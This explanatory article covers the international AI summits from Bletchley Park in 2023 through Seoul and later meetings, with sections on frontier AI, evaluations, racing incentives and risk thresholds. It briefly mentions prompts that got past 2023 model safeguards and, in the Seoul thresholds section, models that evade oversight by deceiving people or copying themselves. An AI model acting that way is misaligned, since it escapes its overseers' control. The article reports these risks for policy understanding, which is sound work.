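# The AI Safety Summits and International Coordination on Frontier AI

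## What the AI summits are and why governments began them

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted the later ones. Heads of government and ministers attend, together with company executives, researchers and civil society groups. The summits are not based on a treaty. Each host picks the name, theme and guest list, and at the end many of the governments present endorse a joint text that is not legally binding.

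The UK government limited attendance at its summit to around 100 people and the main agenda to two dangers, according to its public guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). One was misuse, for instance by someone using an AI model to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system does not act as the people responsible for it intend. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national policy and to international bodies already working on them.

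The summits began when they did largely because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Governments responded separately at first, as the think tank Brookings recounted in *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024). The White House obtained voluntary promises from seven AI companies, Chinese regulators wrote rules for generative AI, and the European Union added duties to its AI Act for the models that power such chatbots. But no government alone could settle what to do about a model that a company had built in another jurisdiction.

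### Frontier AI and how developers test it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and those about to exceed them. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing code, translating and answering exam questions. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, cites the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which learn by predicting the next word across huge quantities of text. The paper's definition excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because it performs a narrower range of tasks. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses a slightly wider definition that includes specialised systems with comparably harmful capabilities.

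The models that meet this definition change as the field advances. The models behind ChatGPT in 2023 left the frontier long ago, though they can still do everything they could do then. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, by the law firm Bristows, quotes a different test, which researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and other organisations proposed in July 2023. Their test is whether a model could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A model that meets this test still meets it after newer models appear, but someone first has to find out what the model can do.

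An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might ask a model to design a cyberattack, first directly and then with a prompt that pushes it to start its answer by agreeing, and count how often it complies each time. According to the UK government's discussion paper, simple tricks like this often defeated the safeguards of 2023. If a model succeeds at a task, it has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a better prompt, a new software tool or some cheap extra training may bring it out. Users of the early models frequently found abilities that evaluations before release had missed.

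A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The central part of a framework is its risk threshold, the level of capability or risk that requires stronger protection or a halt. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments agreed to work on shared thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help in building biological or chemical weapons as an example. A company might set that threshold at the point where evaluations show that a novice gets markedly closer to a working weapon with the model than with a search engine. It would then not release the model until it had blocked that help.

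### The coordination problem

Even if one government makes its own developers do all of this, it has no authority over models developed abroad, and people can use a model in countries whose regulators have never examined it. The UK government compared the situation to carbon emissions. A company that emits carbon bears only a small part of the damage, so it has too little reason to cut back. An AI developer likewise bears only part of the harm its model may do.

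Few governments have direct authority over the developers. Training a leading model already cost tens of millions of pounds in 2023, and the discussion paper anticipated costs in the hundreds of millions or billions. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the promises AI companies made at Seoul, lists the first 16 signatories. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada, China and France. The other 22 of the 28 countries represented at Bletchley had no signatory headquartered there. They included the United Kingdom, which hosted the summit, although Google's DeepMind laboratory is based in London.

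Competition also discourages testing, because testing takes time and a developer that delays a release may lose customers to one that does not. States that see AI as a source of economic or military strength face the same pressure. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when talks can and cannot solve this problem.

In this example, two sides, A and B, each choose to be careful or to rush. They may be companies or states. The tables below list A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented.

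*Illustrative payoff table: the prisoner's dilemma*

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A does better by rushing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

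*Illustrative payoff table: the stag hunt*

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by matching B. If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 3 by rushing, perhaps because a rushed model is likely to harm the side that built it. If B rushes, A still does better by rushing, getting 2 instead of 1. It is therefore stable for both sides to be careful once each expects the other to be, but it is also stable for both to rush.

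In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Being careful then gives A an average of 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, while rushing gives 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Being careful is better for A when p is greater than one half. Anything that honestly raises A's estimate, such as published test results or visits between laboratories, can therefore change the outcome. Information about the danger may also help, since a state that expected to gain from rushing may learn that it would be among the victims.

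That reassurance doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma. The same calculation gives 1 + 2p for care and 2 + 2p for rushing, so rushing stays one point ahead however much A trusts B. An agreement has to change the payoffs. If inspectors detect a rush with probability q and the penalty is F points, the expected penalty qF must exceed 1. A 2-point penalty is too small if inspectors catch 40% of violations, since the expected penalty is 0.8, but large enough if they catch 60%, which raises it to 1.2.

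Verification can sometimes work without a formal penalty if the two sides face the same choice repeatedly. Each can promise to be careful as long as the other is, and to rush in every later round if the other breaks the deal. With the numbers above, a state that cheats gains one point once and loses one point in every later round, which leaves it worse off if it values each round at more than half as much as the one before. The threat depends on someone noticing the breach, and it no longer deters cheating if a single rush could decide the whole contest.

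The true payoffs for frontier AI are unknown, and which game fits may differ by risk. Loss of control looks more like the stag hunt, because a system that escapes its developer may well harm the developer's own country first. Commercial racing looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, because most of the harm falls on outsiders. The governments at Bletchley chose remedies that suit the stag hunt: shared science, evaluation and more openness from companies, with no inspectors or penalties. Those remedies are weak against a government that believes it gains by racing. One such government is enough to start a race, because in both tables the best response to a rival that rushes is to rush too. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (AP, November 2026) reported that US President Donald Trump had made winning the AI race against China a top priority and had dismissed the need for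 international guardrails.

### Who must comply and who checks

Whether an agreement can supply verification or penalties depends largely on its legal form.

| Instrument | Who must comply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that ratify it, under international law | The other parties, or a body that the treaty sets up |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts it | Auditors, customers or regulators, once it applies |
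| Declaration | No one in law; governments give a political promise | No one with formal authority |
| Voluntary commitment | The company or state that made it, on its word alone | The maker itself, and outsiders as far as it discloses enough |

A treaty can provide for inspections and sanctions, though many provide for neither. A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure, such as a common method for testing a model. Bodies such as ISO and IEEE were still working on AI standards when the Bletchley summit met, so a government that wanted to require an accepted safety test had little to refer to.

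Declarations and voluntary commitments are quicker to agree, and they have been the main products of the summits. In the Bletchley text, governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open, and each remains free to regulate as it sees fit. The companies' Seoul promises, in the AGORA copy, are more specific and include a pledge not to develop or deploy a model if nothing can keep its risks below certain thresholds. However, the companies set those thresholds themselves and may withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. A legislature can later turn such a promise into law, but until then the main consequence of breaking it is embarrassment.

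### The forums that already existed

Four international efforts on AI were under way by late 2023, and the UK government presented its summit as an addition to them.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The principles are not legally binding. They set out that AI should be transparent, robust and accountable and should respect human rights, and they include policy recommendations for governments.

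Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020 with 15 founding members. It brought experts from governments, universities and companies into working groups on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. These groups produced research and practical projects.

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, they issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The process came closest of the four efforts to the summit's subject, because following the code involves testing models for dangerous capabilities.

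The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, was negotiating a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This was the only one of the four meant to produce a treaty. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and deals more with people's rights than with testing frontier models.

China belonged to none of these groups, although in 2019 it had endorsed G20 principles drawn from the OECD's. A forum without China could not address a race that included it, so Britain's invitation to Beijing was one of the clearest differences between Bletchley and earlier forums.

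### The summits from 2023 to 2028

The summits have grown and now cover a wider subject. Participants from over 100 countries took part in the Paris summit, according to the joint statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). By the time of the New Delhi summit, Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) described the meetings as exchanges on the opportunities and risks of AI in society and in areas such as medicine, climate and agriculture. The time between summits has also lengthened, from between six and seven months for Bletchley and Seoul to a planned 16 months for New Delhi and Geneva.

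Sources differ on the dates of the New Delhi meeting. *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, gives 16 to 20 February. *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian government agency NeGD, gives 18 and 19 February, which probably covers only the high-level sessions. The Geneva dates come from *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva meeting before hosting its own in 2028.

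| Summit | Date | Host | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
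| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | None yet |
| AI summit of 2028 | 2028 | United Arab Emirates | None yet |

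## The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, ahead of talks in Washington with US President Joe Biden. A week earlier, dozens of AI experts had warned that the technology could endanger humanity in ways similar to pandemics or nuclear weapons. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions this warning and says that Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May. According to Morningstar's *UK PM Sunak talks Ukraine with Biden, seeks to boost post-Brexit UK*, he also wanted Britain to host a future global regulator for AI.

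On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit, which were narrower than the earlier aims. It wanted participants to reach a shared understanding of frontier risks, agree how to continue international talks, identify safety measures for individual organisations, find subjects for joint research, and show how safe AI could do good. None called for a regulator or binding rules.

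Matt Clifford, an investor in technology start-ups, was one of the two representatives Sunak appointed to prepare the summit. Six days after it ended, he and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, answered questions from MPs in a session transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Clifford said the hurry was due to the pace of investment. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He expected developers to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models due in 2024, and neither they nor the government could tell beforehand what those models would be able to do. If the government waited to find out, it would learn at the same time as the public, including anyone who wanted to misuse them.

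The summit focused on frontier AI for the same reason. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also covered some specialised systems, because nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be. The government had already set up a £100 million expert group, the Foundation Model Taskforce, to help Britain adopt safe AI. According to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk.

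### The guest list and the invitation to China

The government said it capped attendance at around 100 participants to keep the discussion small and focused, while Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Clifford had attributed the limit to the size of the venue. About 150 representatives attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Organisations without an invitation could take part in four earlier events, which the government ran with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. Members of the public could question Clifford on X and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, on LinkedIn.

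China was the most disputed guest. In June the government had said that Sunak would stress the role of "likeminded allies" in developing a framework for AI, a description that did not fit China. Shortly before the summit, BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, described criticism of the invitation and cited reports that Beijing's influence there would be limited. Clifford argued for inviting China because it was, on most measures, the second-biggest power in AI.

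Including China also posed a practical difficulty, because testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon draws on national security knowledge that Britain shares with its allies but not with China. The organisers therefore divided the programme. China endorsed the governments' shared description of the danger and took full part in the first day, which dealt with risks in general, and in a meeting of ministers on the second. It was not included in a separate session on the second day about governments' plans for testing particular models, which Clifford said was for "like-mindeds" only.

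### What the companies published beforehand

In September Donelan asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October. The chair's summary also lists Inflection. The government published its own guide the same day, setting out 42 practices in nine categories.

The most consequential category was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company would adopt a safety framework with risk thresholds and decide in advance whom to notify if it found a danger. Other practices included having outside experts try to break into a company's systems, labeling AI-generated content, and checking for training data that the UK government said might give a model dangerous abilities.

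The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* describes the practices as a point of reference, not as policy that companies must enact. The guide itself, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, says that the companies are best placed to judge which practices apply to them.

Outside researchers soon compared the replies with the guide. For *AI Safety Policies*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues organised a group of 15 people with backgrounds in AI safety, regulation and forecasting. They gave a company two points for each practice its policy met, one if it "maybe" met it and none if it did not. A perfect score was 84 points. At least two people checked each score.

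| Company | Score | Where it lost most points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data; it seems to have thought the question concerned only users' data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling; its policy was still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling; it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling; it had not yet published its policy |
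| Amazon | 58% | Sharing information about its models with governments and auditors |
| Meta | 48% | Protecting its models from theft and preventing their misuse |

Meta scored slightly below 50%, the score for a policy so vague that it "maybe" met all 42 practices. This was partly because Meta supported open-source AI, in which a developer lets anyone download the full model and so gives up much of its control over how people use it. All six companies met the practice of doing safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too loosely. None met the practices of inviting outsiders to examine their training data or preparing to withdraw a model quickly in an emergency. The most important gap was in capability scaling, where only Anthropic had published a policy.

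The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A short reply such as Amazon's could lose points for leaving out things the company was doing, and a long one could gain points for promises the company would not keep. The scores also take the government's list as the standard. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, published on 31 October 2023 by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of highly advanced AI, questions the list as well as the companies' policies. It calls most of the requests reasonable but says that independent risk assessments were "glaringly missing". It judges none of the companies' policies "close to adequate", though it considers some much better than others.

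The request did start a practice that spread. An updated version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the testing organisation METR, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Most of the growth, however, followed the promises companies made in Seoul.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. The declaration is little more than two pages long. New Zealand, which had not attended, joined in October 2024.

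The governments first addressed AI already in use in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice. They listed issues that need attention, including fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight, and called them all critically important. They also noted that AI could manipulate content or generate deceptive material.

The Bletchley Declaration's section on frontier AI names misuse and loss of control, the two dangers on the summit's agenda. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that make disinformation worse. They attributed the risks partly to the fact that no one fully understands what the models can do. The declaration's strongest sentence refers to "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

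It was new for the United States and China to both sign a sentence like that, and this is the main reason people still cite the Declaration. But it commits them to very little. It describes catastrophe as possible but does not estimate how likely it is or how soon it might come. Much of the public debate in 2023 was framed in terms of "extinction" and "existential risk", but neither term appears in the text. Governments could easily endorse it whether they thought the danger was remote or imminent.

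The governments said that developers of the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing and evaluation. They encouraged these developers to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. Because this request covers only plans, a company could meet it by publishing a policy such as those of 27 October. It would not have to publish any test results, let an outsider check them, or hold back a model that did badly.

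The states set themselves two tasks. The first was to identify the risks they share and build a common scientific understanding of them. For this, they promised to support an international research network, and ministers at the summit also commissioned a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The second task was for each country to develop policies that fit the level of risk, working together "as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches may differ. One country could therefore require a licence for every frontier model while another relied on companies' promises, and both would comply with the Declaration. The Declaration set no deadline except to meet again in 2024.

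The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), described the Declaration as agreement on the urgent need to "collectively manage" the risks. The text is more cautious. On frontier risks, the governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Clifford told MPs that the organisers had to keep the Declaration "relatively high-level", and he considered China's presence worth that.

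The text sets no risk threshold and does not mention military uses of AI. It also does not settle the argument over open-source models, which Clifford named as one of the hardest subjects of the talks. Supporters value these models because anyone can examine and adapt them, and do not want a few American companies to control the technology. Opponents point out that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

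Participants discussed stronger measures than those in the Declaration, and the chair's summary records eight subjects for later summits. Several participants expected that governments would eventually have to turn voluntary commitments into law. Another suggestion was to treat certain models as dangerous until someone had shown them to be safe. A developer would then have to pass a series of "gates" before releasing a model, whereas otherwise a regulator would need grounds to stop the release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, set limits on how often a system may fail, or require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants adopted none of these ideas but agreed to return to them.

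### The second day and the testing statement

On 2 November the summit split into two sessions. Donelan chaired one, where ministers from all 28 countries, including China, discussed the scientific report. Sunak chaired the other, where a smaller group of governments met the developers. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that group's conclusions and lists ten countries and the European Union.

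| Region | Joined the Declaration and the testing statement | Joined the Declaration only |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | – | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Americas | Canada, United States | Brazil, Chile |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | China, India, Indonesia, Philippines |
| Europe | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom, European Union | Ireland, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine |
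| Middle East | – | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |

Ten companies are listed alongside the governments: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine, presumably because Google owns DeepMind. Seven had already made voluntary promises to the White House that year. The organisers added Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral, the latter partly because it favoured open-source models.

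The participants agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, including for threats to national security and public safety. Developers are responsible for testing their own models, but governments have an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations take place. Each government would take responsibility for models developed in its own country and plan to share test results with countries where people will use those models, if it could do so safely. The governments also planned to invest in their own testing staff and eventually develop shared standards. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same time to contribute to this work, and the United States had just announced one of its own.

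Clifford gave the MPs two reasons for involving governments in testing that companies were already doing. The first was that companies lack the secret knowledge needed to test for the most serious cyber and biological threats. The second was competition. He said OpenAI had no serious rival when it spent six months testing the finished GPT-4, but by late 2023 a developer would lose customers with each further month of testing. A common rule requiring tests before release is one way out of this prisoner's dilemma, if all the competitors follow it. In a survey of nine countries that the government published before the summit, a majority in each country wanted independent experts to test powerful AI, ranging from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore.

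Testers were meant to receive a model in the same form as the public. A chat window was enough if people would use the model only that way, but if customers would be able to retrain it on their own data, testers had to try that too. For an open-source model, they had to test the full model. Britain did not ask companies to hand over the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to run a copy. It did obtain access without logging, so that no company could use the testers' questions to train a later model.

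The strength of the companies' commitment is less clear than the publicity suggested. The UK government presented the statement as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies. The chair's summary records that the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and Clifford told MPs that they had agreed to provide access. But the statement does not explicitly promise either. In it, governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and the detailed plans that follow are those of the governments. It also does not specify what should happen if a test finds something dangerous, so a company could give testers access, receive a bad result and release the model anyway. Clifford conceded that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

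Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, asked why China had not joined. Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had never meant to include China. He said the issue was mainly one of jurisdiction, since Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western companies did not serve customers inside it. He also believed that Beijing already controlled its developers more strictly than any Western government did. He thought China would probably never come under the same testing regime, but hoped the two sides' standards would move closer over time.

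Jurisdiction can only partly explain why China was left out of the testing statement. Seventeen other countries at Bletchley were also missing from it, including India and Brazil, whose citizens used Western models every day. Clifford's other criteria, aligned values and a long history of security cooperation, fit the list better. His description of two separate markets also omits open-source models, which people can download across borders. The races that most worried governments were between states as well as companies, and a testing scheme without China gave neither Washington nor Beijing new information about what the other country's laboratories were doing.

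### The objections and the organisers' replies

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents British unions. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. Cantwell-Corn (2023), who worked for Connected by Data, published long extracts in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

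The signatories thought the summit was too concerned with remote dangers. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, that an algorithm might fire a worker or judge a loan applicant by postcode, and that police forces were using discredited software to predict crime. Damini Satija of Amnesty International warned in *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) against letting "speculative discourses" about existential threats lead the debate. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were using automated systems that exposed citizens to error and bias.

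The organisers answered that they had left such harms to national policy and other international bodies rather than ignored them. Clifford told MPs that he regarded bias as a safety risk. One roundtable at Bletchley opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to users whose messages suggested they were working class. The chair's summary confirms that many participants wanted governments to tackle present and future risks together, though they disagreed about which should come first.

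That reply depends on national policy being adequate, and the MPs were not convinced. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers it needed to deal with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people) before the coming election. Mian did not know. He said the government was still considering the question and had no current plans for AI legislation. Clark welcomed the work on frontier models but wanted the government to deal with both kinds of risk at once.

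The letter's signatories also complained that the people most affected by AI had had little part in setting the agenda. They called Bletchley a "closed door event" at which the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions had been denied proper representation. Mian thought the press had exaggerated the exclusion. He pointed out that civil society groups did attend, that the government had published their names, and that they came from both sides of the argument over present and future risks.

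Both accounts can be true, because "civil society" includes many kinds of organisations. An AI safety research institute is as much a part of it as a trade union, but the institute cannot represent warehouse workers. The four preparatory events did little to correct this, since the partners were two learned academies, a research institute and an industry association. Donelan had also held a roundtable with civil society groups in late August, but by then the government had already made frontier risks its main subject.

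The letter's third complaint was that frontier AI systems were "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Economists call this danger regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry, for instance by imposing costs that only large firms can afford. Clifford rejected the charge, arguing that the summit's approach put the burden on those best able to carry it. He said a handful of very large companies would open their models to testers, while a small business that used one of those models would face no new demands. Mian added that the government was building its own testing team so that companies would not be "marking their own homework".

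Clifford's answer deals well with the fear that safety rules would crush small competitors, but less well with the complaint about influence. The companies decided for themselves which of the 42 practices applied to them and were still negotiating the terms on which the government could test their models. Although its author was far more worried about future dangers than the letter's signatories were, the MIRI review made a similar criticism, that the government had not asked for independent risk assessments.

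## The Seoul summit of May 2024

The Indian news site ThePrint reported that the participants at Bletchley agreed to hold a summit every six months to keep pace with the technology. South Korea would host a largely virtual meeting in May 2024, and France would host the next one in person. In *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT called the May event a "mini virtual summit". The plan was to review what governments had done since Bletchley and prepare the agenda for the next full summit. By May the event had grown, with ministers meeting in person in Seoul and governments endorsing three joint texts.

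Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May. On the first day, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Rishi Sunak chaired a small online session for leaders. Nam (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that the hosts invited the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia and the heads of organisations such as the UN and the OECD. They also asked some company executives to explain how they were keeping their Bletchley promises.

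On the second day, Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, and Michelle Donelan chaired a larger meeting for ministers, in which China took part. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) split the meeting into two parts. The first was about safety, including the work of the new AI safety institutes and the interim version of the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. The second, on "sustainability and resilience", covered AI's energy use and its effects on jobs, disinformation and bias.

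### The three government texts

The three Seoul texts have different signatories, though news reports often treat them as one agreement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals; support for AI safety institutes |
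| Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, annexed to the Declaration | The same ten countries and the EU | Cooperation on research and testing |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Work on thresholds for severe risk; measures for innovation and inclusivity |

The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten had joined the testing statement at Bletchley. According to The Asia Business Daily, Yoon said the Seoul Declaration was significant because it raised an agreement between ministers to the level of heads of government. But it had far fewer signatories than the Bletchley Declaration. India, Brazil and China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, did not endorse this one.

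In the Declaration, the leaders backed the G7's voluntary code for developers and noted the safety promises that 16 companies made at the same summit, but took on no new duties themselves. They also called for "interoperability" between national rules, so that a company that had met one country's requirements would not have to start again in the next.

The statement of intent lists ways governments might work together on the science of testing. They could share information about what models can do, monitor harmful incidents, and exchange evaluations or build them jointly. The signatories also wanted their testing methods to be compatible. If two institutes test the same model with different questions and scoring, neither can tell whether the other has found a new danger or merely used a harder test. The leaders expressed only a "shared ambition" to develop a network of institutes, and most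 of the steps on their list are things that cooperation "may include". Brookings overstated this when it wrote that the statement committed its signatories to creating a network.

The Ministerial Statement has the broadest support of the three. Compared with the Bletchley Declaration, it gained Mexico and New Zealand and lost Brazil, China and Ireland. All 27 signatories recognised their increasing role in "promoting" outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their countries, if those models could pose severe risks. Seventeen of them, including India, had not joined the Bletchley testing statement, which referred to ensuring, rather than promoting, such evaluations.

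### Innovation and inclusivity

The Bletchley summit had concentrated on the dangers of frontier AI, but in Seoul the governments gave innovation and inclusivity the same formal status as safety. On innovation, the ministers supported the use of AI in public services, manufacturing, logistics and finance, and better access to AI resources for small firms and universities. On inclusivity, they promised to promote AI education and linguistic diversity and to encourage developing countries to take part in joint work.

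Some of this matched the host's priorities. Lee had already promoted low-power AI chips at Bletchley, and the ministers' text encourages companies to use them. His ministry had also told other governments at Bletchley that South Korea wanted as little regulation as possible, to avoid holding back the industry.

The wider agenda had supporters outside government too. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, by the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, describes a discussion at the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summits. Many of the panellists were glad that "safety" had gone from the summit's title, because they could now talk about known harms as well as existential risks. The wider agenda partly met the complaint in the open letter to Sunak before Bletchley, and the ministers did discuss jobs and bias. But the UK government's published list of participants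 includes no trade union.

Other observers thought the summit had lost its focus. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Washington think tank CSIS, finds "some merit" in the criticism that the new topics diluted what had made Bletchley unique. Many other forums already discussed AI and economic growth, but few brought governments together to discuss the most dangerous models.

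The summit's texts focus more on safety than its agenda did. Brookings noted that they contain little about next steps on innovation or inclusivity compared with safety. The only work the ministers hoped to finish before the Paris summit was the final scientific report and proposals on thresholds, both of which concerned safety. The emphasis shifted more after Seoul, when French officials told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics in Paris.

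### Thresholds for severe risk

The ministers' most specific plan was to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could bring a model to that point. They would work with companies, researchers and civil society, and their "ambition" was to have proposals ready to consider before the Paris summit.

The phrase about mitigations means that the threshold applies to a model's danger without adequate safeguards, so a developer could still release a model that crossed it if the safeguards were good enough.

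The ministers gave two examples of severe risk:

- A model might meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

The second example refers to a "capability or propensity", and the two need different tests. To measure capability, a tester can instruct a model to deceive someone and see whether it succeeds. To measure propensity, the tester gives it an ordinary task and watches whether it deceives anyone without being told to. The example also improves on Bletchley by turning the general fear of losing control into particular behaviours that testers can look for. However, the examples omit cyberattacks, which had especially concerned the governments at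 Bletchley.

The UK government's press release announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". In the statement itself, the ministers did not promise to adopt the same thresholds or decide what a government should do about a model that crossed one. They also left open how much help counts as "meaningful", which is the hardest part of setting a threshold for weapons.

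### What became of the thresholds

The OECD did much of the work that followed. It consulted the public from 26 July to 10 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds*. In its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the OECD asked whether governments should base thresholds on computing power, what else they could use, and what requirements should apply to a system above a threshold.

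A compute threshold covers any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers can calculate that amount in advance, but it only roughly indicates what the model will be able to do. A capability threshold is based on the model's performance in evaluations, which is more closely related to the danger but harder to measure. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for instance the yearly probability of a disaster, which nobody can measure directly.

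On 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, the OECD and AISI brought together regulators, companies and researchers at an official side event. The programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cites the ambition of the Seoul ministers. Speakers from the nuclear and aviation industries took part because those industries already use numerical limits. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that American aviation rules limit the probability of failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to one in a billion per flight hour.

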